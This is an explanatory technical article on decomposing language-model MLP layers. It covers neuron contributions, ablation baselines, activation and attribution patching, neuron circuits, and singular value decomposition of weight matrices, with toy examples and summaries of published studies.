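# Decomposing MLP layers in language models by rank restoration and neuron mapping

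## What an MLP layer computes and what it means to take one apart

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing one input vector through a wide hidden layer to produce one output vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, including what a given MLP layer contributes to a prediction. A vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers is hard to interpret directly, so they split the layer into smaller parts, remove or restore some of them, and observe how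 the predictions change.

### The residual stream and the logits

At each token position a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019 and still the field's favourite test object, it starts as a learned vector for the token plus a learned vector for its position. Each attention layer and each MLP layer then adds its output. For block i, in a simplified form of the notation that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use:

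mid_i = resid_(i−1) + attention_i

resid_i = mid_i + MLP_i

Each layer adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is there, so the last state is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives this sum in full. The sum makes it meaningful to ask how much one layer contributes to a prediction. However, each layer normalises the stream (rescales it to a standard size) before using it, so its input depends on the size of everything the earlier layers added. The sum is still exact, but treating the stream as a purely additive channel is an approximation, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

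After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "Rome" a logit of 10, the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of "Rome".

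### Plain and gated layers

A plain MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the normalised residual-stream vector, with d_model entries. W_in is a matrix with d_mlp rows, b_in is a list of d_mlp constants, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. The simplest σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GELU and Swish are smooth versions of it, with Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). W_out maps the d_mlp hidden values back to d_model entries, and the layer then adds the constant vector b_out. In BERT-base, an early Google model, d_model is 768 and d_mlp is 3,072. This fourfold widening is common, but Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that it is an engineering habit with no general theoretical justification.

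A neuron is one of the d_mlp hidden units. Its read vector is its row of W_in, its write vector is its column of W_out, and its activation a is the number that comes out of σ. Taken column by column, the formula becomes a sum:

MLP(x) = a_1 · w_out,1 + a_2 · w_out,2 + … + b_out

Each term is a neuron contribution, an activation times a write vector. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "neuron" to mean an entry of the output MLP(x), so its counts of important neurons are not comparable with other papers' counts of hidden units.

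Many newer models use a gated layer, which has a second matrix on the input side:

MLP(x) = W_out · (Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This version is called SwiGLU, and with GELU in place of Swish it is called GEGLU. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, reports that OLMo and Llama use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GEGLU. Other papers write W_up for W_in and W_down for W_out. A gated neuron has two read vectors, w_gate and w_in, and adds Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out to the stream.

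A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its write vector. The second factor lets a gated neuron subtract as well. With a gate value of 2 and an "in" value of −3, for example, it subtracts about 5.3 times its write vector. The gate and "in" values have four possible combinations of signs, and the same neuron can behave quite differently in each.

### Rank, superposition and polysemantic neurons

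The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A matrix of rank one sends every input to some multiple of a single fixed vector. In BERT-base, W_out has 3,072 columns but a rank of at most 768, because each column has 768 entries. The write vectors therefore can't all be independent, and different sets of activations can produce the same output.

Features are the properties of the input that a model represents. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Measuring one feature by a dot product then also picks up minus one half of any other that is active, which does little harm if the three seldom occur together.

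If features are overlapping directions, they need not line up with single neurons, so we should expect polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A mild case is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, which Gerstner and Schütze inspected on about 20 million tokens. Its write vector lies close to the direction for the token "again". When its gate and "in" values are both negative, which happens 17.34% of the time, its strongest activations mostly fall where "again" would be a plausible next word, such as after "once". When the gate value is positive and the "in" value is negative, which happens 67.7% of the time, its strongest activations usually come before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern for the other two sign combinations.

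Researchers disagree about how much superposition undermines the neuron as a unit of analysis. Some now study learned directions instead. Others take a middle position, reported by Gerstner and Schütze, that interpretable features are combinations of a few neurons, and sometimes just one neuron. The sum of neuron contributions is exact in either case, but superposition casts doubt on whether the individual terms mean anything.

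### Ablation and the choice of baseline

To ablate a component is to replace its value with some baseline while the model runs. The component can be a neuron, a direction, an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) or a whole MLP layer. Li and Janson measure the damage as a loss gap:

Δ = P(ablated model) − P(intact model)

P is the average KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of the intact model. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

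Researchers use several baselines. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero. Mean ablation uses the output's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on an input constructed to match the original in everything except the detail under study. Optimal ablation, proposed by Li and Janson, uses the constant that minimizes Δ, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean.

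These choices give different answers because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It removes the component's information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Their smallest example has two inputs, two labels and one component that tells the inputs apart. A model that has only lost the component's information should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input removes the same information, but the model then gives the wrong label a probability of one, for an infinite loss.

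Another problem with zero ablation is that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input. The activation carries no information about the input, and mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation removes a constant vector that later layers may rely on. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes it for attention heads, zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The mean is the best constant replacement if everything downstream is linear and the measure is squared error, but neither condition usually holds in a transformer.

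Li and Janson compared the baselines on GPT-2-small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. Their prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John".

| Baseline | Average Δ | Optimal Δ as a share of this Δ (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
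| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, a better constant would have avoided about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The last column matters as much because it shows that zero ablation also ranks the components differently, so a list of the "most important" parts of this model would change with the baseline.

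A short proof supports using the optimal constant. Any replacement that ignores the input, even a random one, is an average over constants, so it does at least as much damage on average as the best constant. Optimal Δ is therefore the least damage an input-independent replacement can do. Li and Janson raise two fair objections. If a component normally carries exact information, there may be no neutral constant. The tuned constant may also bring out mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The method also requires an optimisation for every component. Zero is still the better choice for someone who wants to know what happens when a part is switched off, such as a person pruning a model.

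GPT-2 may exaggerate the difference between ablating units by setting them to zero and setting them to their mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most selective for a grammatical phenomenon and correlated the drops in accuracy under these two baselines. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations are close to zero, so the two baselines are nearly the same. GPT-2's average activations are often further from zero. The comparison didn't include resampled or optimal values, which could still give different results in the newer models.

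The choice of replacement values matters more when a researcher keeps a small part of the model and ablates the rest, because it heavily affects how small a part seems sufficient. Li and Janson searched for the best subnetworks of 1,000 connections out of GPT-2-small's 32,491. They report that replacing the ablated connections' values with optimal constants allowed a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using means, and 88% lower than using resampled values.

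### What one can split, and what to settle first

One can split an MLP layer's weights, its hidden activations, or its output vector. The weights are fixed after training, so a split of them applies to every input. The hidden activations are d_mlp numbers that change with each token, and one can analyze them neuron by neuron, in groups, or as patterns across a dataset. The output vector has d_model entries and can be divided into neuron contributions or into directions. For example, Liu and colleagues applied independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, to MLP outputs from GPT-2 and two larger models.

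Because of the nonlinearity, only some of these splits add up. If W_out is the sum of two matrices, the layer's output is exactly the sum of what the two produce, plus b_out. This doesn't hold for W_in, since ReLU(3 − 2) is 1 but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. Removing a piece of W_in changes which neurons are active, so the outputs computed from each piece separately need not sum to the layer's output. A gated layer also multiplies two readings of the input, which adds another interaction between the pieces.

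Before any of this a researcher has to fix the behaviour. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, show how much turns on it. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Neurons selected on one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, and on tasks in reasoning domains by less than 0.5%. To call a neuron important without naming the task is to say very little. (Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean baselines.)

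The inputs have to be chosen with the same care, because the mean and the optimal constant both depend on them. Even prompt length can matter. Li and Janson average separately at each token position. At the last position of the longest prompt, that average would be the prompt's own value, so ablation would leave in the information it is meant to remove. They pool the later positions to avoid this.

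Researchers must also choose whether to compare the ablated model with the correct answers or with the intact model's predictions. When scored against correct answers, an ablated model can do better than the intact one on a narrow task, since training may have given up some performance on that task to improve on others. Li and Janson prefer the intact model's predictions partly for this reason, and partly because a full probability distribution carries more information per prompt than a single right answer. Their choice seems the better default for explaining what a model does, as opposed to what it gets right.

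### Rank restoration

Rank restoration is a working name for a family of experiments. A researcher cuts a layer's weights or activations down to a few directions, usually by singular value decomposition, which orders the directions by size. The researcher then adds the removed directions back, one at a time or in groups, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns, often as a fraction of the gap between the damaged and the intact model. Each step is familiar, but there is no established method by this name and no founding paper. In the theoretical literature that Cirrincione discusses, "restoring rank" instead means that MLP layers keep the representations of different tokens from becoming alike.

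The method also has the baseline problem, because truncating a layer ablates most of its directions. Plain truncation sets those directions to zero, so some of the behaviour that returns at each step may return only because a harmful zero has been removed. Li and Janson describe an alternative for testing whether a subspace holds all the relevant information in a component. It keeps the component's projection onto the subspace and fills the directions outside it with an optimal constant.

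## Splitting an MLP's output into neuron contributions

The output of an MLP layer, plain or gated, is exactly the sum of its neuron contributions plus the constant vector b_out. All of the layer's nonlinearity is in the activations, so once the model has computed those for a token, it only has to add the contributions and b_out. Because b_out belongs to no neuron, a decomposition must count it separately.

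This toy model has a layer with three neurons, a two-dimensional residual stream and no bias. The last column below is each contribution's dot product with the direction (1, −1), which stands for the logit of token A minus the logit of token B.

| Neuron | Activation | Write vector | Contribution | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | −2 |
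| 3 | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Sum | | | (1.5, 2.5) | −1 |

The layer favours token B by 1. Setting the second neuron to zero changes the total to +1, so the layer then favours token A.

Signed values are safer to report than shares of the total. Neuron 1's share would be −200%, because large positive and negative terms cancel. The signed values also use zero activation as the baseline for each neuron. If neuron 2's average activation were 1.5, replacing its value with that average would move the total only from −1 to −0.5, so token B would stay ahead.

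Neither the activation nor the write vector is a good measure of a neuron's importance by itself. In a gated layer, doubling a neuron's w_in and halving its w_out doubles the activation and halves the write vector, but their product stays the same, so the layer's output doesn't change.

### From contributions to logits

In a real model, the direction comes from the unembedding matrix. If u_A and u_B are the columns for tokens A and B, the direction that favors A over B is u_A − u_B. The difference between two logits is usually more informative than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that raises the logits of A and B equally doesn't change how likely A is relative to B.

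The complication is the final normalisation. Llama's version divides the stream by s, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. One can fold the constants into u_A and u_B, but s depends on the whole vector. If we take s from the actual run and treat it as a fixed number, the logit difference splits exactly:

logit_A − logit_B = (1/s) · Σ (u_A − u_B) · c

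The sum runs over every term c in the final stream, which means the starting vector, the attention outputs, the biases and the neuron contributions of all layers. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average entry, which is a linear step and causes no trouble, and adds a constant at the end.)

If the toy layer's output were the entire final stream, s would be about 2.06 and the three terms would be 0.97, −0.97 and −0.49. These add up to the model's logit difference of −0.49. Normalising each contribution by its own size would instead give 1.41, −1.41 and −2, for an incorrect total of −2.

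Holding s fixed gives exact neuron contributions for the original run, but it doesn't exactly predict the result of removing a neuron. Removing neuron 2 makes the residual stream smaller, so s falls to 1.12 and the true logit difference becomes 0.89. Using the old s gives 0.49. Gemma-2 models also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the divisor in that step needs to be held fixed too.

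### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron's term in the final sum is only its direct effect. Later layers also read what the neuron wrote, and their outputs change with it. The usual definitions are as follows:

- The total effect is the change in the logits when one changes the neuron's activation and lets the model recompute everything after it.
- The direct effect is the change when every later layer's output stays as it was and only the neuron's own term in the final sum changes. Measuring it this way is a form of path patching.
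- The indirect effect is what passes through later layers.

To see how far these can come apart, add one later neuron to the toy model and ignore the normalisation. Its activation is ReLU(y − 1), where y is the second coordinate of the stream, and its write vector is (1, 0). With y = 2.5 it adds 1.5 to the first coordinate, so the logit difference is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Now remove neuron 2. Its direct effect was −2, so we might expect the difference to rise by 2. But y falls to 0.5, the later neuron switches off, and the difference only rises to 1. Most of the direct change has disappeared. (Real models do something similar, known as self-repair.)

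Direct effects also miss neurons that contribute through later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with plain MLP layers, adds two numbers below 100. MLP layers 14 to 18 had mostly indirect effects, while layers 19 to 27 acted more directly on the answer's logit. Among the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated total effects, roughly 700 were enough for 80% of the direct effect, and 84% of those came after layer 18. Ranking neurons by direct logit attribution alone would therefore mostly find neurons that output the answer and overlook many that help compute it.

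A neuron's contribution is added to the residual stream at its own token, so a neuron active on an earlier token has no direct effect on the next-token prediction and can affect it only through later attention layers.

### Patching one neuron

Patching measures a total effect by moving an activation from one run to another. The procedure for one neuron is:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one detail and have matching token positions, and a score M such as a logit difference. Call them the clean and the corrupted prompt.
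2. Run the clean prompt and store the neuron's activation at the position of interest.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and record M.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again with the stored activation in place of the neuron's own, and record M once more.
5. Compute the recovery fraction, (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

A value of 1 means that the patch closed the whole gap, and 0 means that it had no effect. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, so patching any of them leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Patching in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, instead shows how much the intact behaviour suffers from losing the neuron's information. This effect can be small if other neurons carry the same information.

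This procedure had an early success at a 48-hour hackathon in 2023, where a team studied how GPT-2-large chooses between " a" and " an" before writing the next word. They found a prompt about picking an apple on which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%, and made the corrupted version by changing "apple" to "lemon". Patching all of MLP layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution.

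The team then checked the neuron in two other ways. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" became the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and was always the top prediction at the highest activations. The neuron's write vector also had a far larger dot product with the direction for " an" than with the directions for nearly all other tokens. The exceptions were mostly variants such as " An" and "an".

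The patching result is for one pair of prompts, and other neurons also write towards " an". Finding the neuron also doesn't explain how the model predicts that a word starting with a vowel is coming. Direct projections had made layer 31 look responsible for almost the whole choice, yet patching it closed only half the gap. The team suggested that a later MLP layer might have kept promoting " a" in the corrupted run, but didn't test this. When they searched for similar neurons by write vector alone, the one they found for " though" also promoted " however". The study still clearly shows that a single neuron can matter a lot for a particular choice, but it gives little idea of how common such neurons are.

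### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Patching needs a separate run for every neuron. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and the cost repeats for each pair of prompts. Gradient attribution, or attribution patching, replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation in the original run, a′ is the value to patch in, and ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes with the activation. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for every neuron in the model. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and M is sensitive to that activation.

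The extended toy model shows how this can fail. As a function of neuron 2's activation a, the logit difference is

M(a) = 1 − a + ReLU(a − 0.5)

At a = 2 the direct and indirect effects cancel, so the slope is zero. The estimated effect of setting a to 0 is therefore 0, although the true effect is +0.5. At a = 0 the slope is −1, so the estimated effect of patching in 2 is −2, four times the true effect of −0.5. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it averages the slope at several points between the two values. Here the exact average is −0.25, and multiplying it by 2 gives −0.5, which matches the true effect.

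Both kinds of error occur in practice. *AtP* (2024) reports two sources of false negatives. When attention is saturated, with nearly all of its weight on one token, a small change has no effect even though a large one would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, as in the toy example, and the paper breaks this cancellation by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports overestimates, based on comparing estimated with measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large. Estimates for single neurons could be more or less accurate.

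Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a more general account. For one neuron, with δ = a′ − a, the error of the linear estimate is

½ · δ² · M″(a) + smaller terms

where M″ is the curvature of M, the rate at which its slope changes. It's tempting to compute the curvature from the neuron's own nonlinearity, which is cheap. Zhang and Wang found that this doesn't work. The curvature that matters comes from the network after the neuron. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

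They propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the linear estimate. A ratio well below 1 suggests the estimate is reliable, while a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. If a component's estimate is doubtful, one can add the curvature term, which takes one more backward pass, or split the change into several steps and correct the estimate at each step. Correcting over five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

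The theory assumes smooth functions, but the toy model has a ReLU. The curvature is zero at both ends, so neither the ratio nor the one-step correction would reveal a problem. GELU and Swish are smooth, but a large enough change can still take a neuron well outside the range where the approximation holds. It seems sensible to use gradients to shortlist neurons, then patch them. A few neurons from outside the shortlist should be patched too, since false negatives won't be on it.

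All of this applies to changing one neuron at a time. If a researcher changes many neurons together, their effects interact in later layers, so the individual estimates may not add up to the joint effect, even if each is accurate.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

For several years, most work on circuits (small sets of components that together produce a behaviour) avoided neurons because researchers expected any behaviour to be spread over too many of them. They instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparison between neurons and SAEs had been unfair to neurons in two ways.

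First, Arora and colleagues use the MLP's hidden activations as the "neurons", whereas earlier comparisons used the coordinates of its output vector. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with those units but not with the output coordinates.

The second is the attribution method, for which they use a variant called RelP that changes only the backward pass. RelP holds the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the sigmoid factor inside Swish constant at their values on that input. This extends the frozen s from the final normalisation to the whole network. The network is then linear except for the product in each gated neuron. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding gives 2 · 3 + 3 · 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient there, so that the scores still add up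 from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in their experiments.

They tested both changes on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts come in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and M is the logit difference between the plural and singular forms of a verb. For each of four sentence types they scored the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the k highest, and set all others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs they then computed

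faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_full − M_empty)

where M_empty is the score with every candidate unit ablated. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that it is enough by itself and that nothing outside it can do the job.

Using hidden activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using output coordinates. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, but RelP closed that gap. The circuit has about 100 neurons according to the paper's abstract, and about 200 for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness according to the detailed results. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Both are tiny compared with the model's 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. In Gemma-2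 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates and came close to SAE features.

This is good evidence against the claim that neuron circuits must be enormous. Neurons also have an advantage over SAEs because they reproduce the layer exactly, whereas an SAE leaves an error term that researchers must either include in the circuit or ignore. But the small counts support only a narrow conclusion, because the sentences follow templates, the attention layers keep running, and mean ablation preserves whatever all the sentences have in common. The circuit carries the distinction between singular and plural, which is only a small part of what the model does to process the sentence. A sparse circuit also isn't necessarily readable, since some of the neurons had automatic descriptions related to plurals or pronouns, but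 others had descriptions with no obvious link to grammar.

RelP's advantage may also depend on the size of the units. On a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary gradient attribution both had an average error of 0.08.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes one step, so Arora and colleagues also tested a two-step task. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An earlier Anthropic study had traced this chain in another model using transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers.

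With no second prompt to compare against, they scored each neuron by its activation times the RelP gradient and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

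They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their set. Changing its activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. This is stronger evidence than the Dallas diagram because it covers many prompts and doesn't depend on choosing a convenient group of neurons. The diagram depends on more human judgement, since the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and picked a multiplier for each group. They also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions. Those 12 may well carry no information about the task, but excluding them makes the circuit look tidier than the one the attribution method returned.

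An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, about 20 hours of one person's work, tried something similar with plain gradient attribution. The experimenter copied activations from the same question about San Francisco, where the answer is Sacramento, into the question about Dallas. Patching selected neurons in layer 19 raised Sacramento's probability from 0.07% to 15.4% and narrowed its logit gap to Austin from 6.15 to 0.43. The linear estimates had predicted an improvement of 7.70 rather than the actual 5.71, as one would expect when several neurons are moved a long way at once. About 88% of the effect came from the last token position. When the experimenter allowed neurons from several layers, Sacramento overtook Austin in 9 of 12 runs, in one case with only five neurons from the late layers. Random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the change reversed the result.

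The controls are useful, but they don't show that the neurons encode facts about California. The experimenter chose the neurons for their predicted effect on this logit difference, so a large effect is unsurprising, as a commenter pointed out at the time. The first nine attempts at steering failed, and the successful ones covered very few prompts. The method also did less in a harder case, on the instruction-tuned version of the model, where patching 2,000 neurons moved a refusal by 7.47 logits when the gap was more than 14.

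### Addition, and a disagreement between two scores

Kantamneni and Tegmark used neuron attribution on a task where a small set of neurons was less likely to be enough. The task was to add two numbers, and GPT-J gave the right sum for 80.5% of 10,000 pairs. They estimated every neuron's total effect by gradient attribution, kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons), and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The model then answered 80% of the prompts correctly. Their patching experiments use only prompts that the intact model gets right, so this result should presumably be compared with 100%, not 80.5%.

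They also found that each neuron's value before the nonlinearity rises and falls regularly with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real values with fitted curves of this kind, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. Arora and colleagues found related neurons in Llama's chat model, including one in layer 21 that contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 1.

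However, the number of neurons needed depends on the score. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that ablating some neurons raised their average logit difference while lowering accuracy. They suggest that the ablation helped some prompts a great deal and others not at all, but they didn't investigate further. Another possible explanation is that their logit difference compares the correct answer's logit before and after an intervention, and ignores competing answers. If an ablation raises the logit for "57" by 1 and the logit for "47" by 2, the score improves even though the model may now answer "47". Kantamneni and Tegmark used accuracy for their 1% figure because the two scores disagreed, and perhaps because of this flaw in the logit difference. But accuracy doesn't change until the top answer flips. Reporting both scores, along with the margin over the strongest wrong answer, would make such a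 disagreement easier to explain.

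## Splitting a layer into low-rank pieces

Neuron contributions give one term per hidden unit. We can also use linear algebra to split the layer into directions ordered by size. Most experiments on a layer's rank start from these directions because they are easy to remove and add back in order.

### The singular value decomposition

One can write any matrix M of rank r as a sum of r rank-one pieces:

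M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Given an input h, piece i computes the dot product v_i · h, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and writes the result along u_i. The input directions v_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions u_i. The singular values are positive and ordered from largest to smallest.

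Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best rank-k approximation of M, in the sense that no matrix of rank k or less has a smaller sum of squared entrywise differences from M. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. It also equals the average squared error in the output if the input entries are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, but the hidden activations of a real layer don't meet these conditions. Even a small squared error can change a prediction if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on.

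Consider a layer with two neurons that write (3, 1) and (3, −1). With activations a_1 and a_2, the output is (3(a_1 + a_2), a_1 − a_2). The SVD of W_out is:

| Piece | Singular value | Input direction | Output direction | Adds to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √18 ≈ 4.24 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 3(a_1 + a_2) on the first axis |
| 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | a_1 − a_2 on the second axis |

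Each piece mixes both neurons, since the first depends on the sum of their activations and the second on the difference. Dropping the second piece turns both write vectors into (3, 0) and keeps 90% (18/20) of the squared size of W_out. But if the logit difference under study depends only on the second coordinate, the truncated layer no longer affects it.

Singular directions and neurons are therefore different units. A neuron has its own nonlinearity, while the strength of a singular piece of W_out is a weighted sum of activations the layer has already computed. Singular directions are always at right angles to one another, unlike the neurons' write vectors, which can overlap. W_out has at most d_model singular pieces, however many neurons the layer has.

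The SVD also depends on how each neuron's scale is split between its read and write vectors, which is arbitrary in both ReLU and gated layers. If we halve the second neuron's write vector and double its read vector and bias to compensate, the singular values become 3.43 and 0.88, and the output directions turn by about 12 degrees.

### Which matrix to decompose

Truncating W_out to rank k is equivalent to projecting the layer's output, before b_out is added, onto the first k output directions. The output therefore varies only along those k directions.

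Truncating W_in to rank k lets the layer read only k directions of the residual stream, but the nonlinearity that follows can make the outputs span more than k dimensions. Suppose W_in has rank one and gives two ReLU neurons the values x and −x. Their activations are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative. If the neurons write (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs span two dimensions although the layer reads only one. More neurons with different biases can add further dimensions. A gated layer has two input matrices, so if only one is truncated, the layer can still read other directions through the other.

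A third option is to run the model on many tokens, stack the layer's output vectors as the rows of a matrix, and decompose that matrix. The first k directions reconstruct those outputs with the smallest total squared error of any k directions. Subtracting the average output first makes this principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance. Otherwise, the first direction may mostly point towards the average, which is the same for every input.

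The two-neuron layer shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose exactly one neuron is active on each token, with an activation of 1, and each is active half the time. The outputs are then (3, 1) and (3, −1). An SVD of the uncentred outputs ranks the first axis highest, as the SVD of W_out did. After centring, the outputs are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so all the variance is on the second axis. A rank-one truncation would therefore keep all the input-dependent variation if it used the centred outputs, and none of it if it used the uncentred outputs or W_out.

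All of these choices rank directions by size. LASER does too, but it uses task performance to choose which matrix to truncate and how far. Learned masks instead select singular directions by their effect on predictions. One can also train the rank-one pieces without requiring them to be orthogonal.

### Reading singular directions as groups of words

The singular directions of MLP weights might still mean something by themselves. Each singular piece of W_in or W_out has one direction with d_model entries. An informal study of GPT-2 models tested whether these directions are meaningful by multiplying each one by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. In GPT-2-medium, many of these lists had a clear theme, such as politics or online business, while random matrices gave no themed lists.

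The researchers then labelled 40 directions of W_in in each of the model's 24 layers by hand, at about three a minute. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Readable directions were more common in deeper layers. The first direction in a layer usually gave only very common words, and directions beyond about the hundredth tended to be unreadable.

To cover more models, the researchers had GPT-3 propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions in every MLP layer of GPT-2-small, medium and large, and used a second prompt to check the answers. About 70–80% of the directions passed, and the share often rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the late ones. GPT-3's labels didn't reproduce a pattern the researchers had found by hand, in which the first and the later singular directions were less readable. The researchers also thought GPT-3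 was biased towards finding themes.

Readers of the study raised several objections:

- Themed lists are weak evidence about what a network does. Latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, applies an SVD to a table of word counts per document and also gives readable directions. The themes may only reflect which words occur together.
- An SVD can't return more directions than the matrix's rank. If a model with 768 dimensions uses 10,000 feature directions, the SVD will miss most of them. The researchers agreed, but suggested that a singular direction might be an average of several related features.
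- If two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their directions, and if they are exactly equal, only the plane that the directions span has any meaning. The researchers replied that the singular values of MLP matrices follow a steady power law. But neighbouring values on a power law get closer together in relative terms, so the objection still has some force further down the order.
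- The study didn't show how much of the model's performance these directions explain. One reader asked what would happen if someone removed every readable direction, or every unreadable one. The researchers hadn't tried it.

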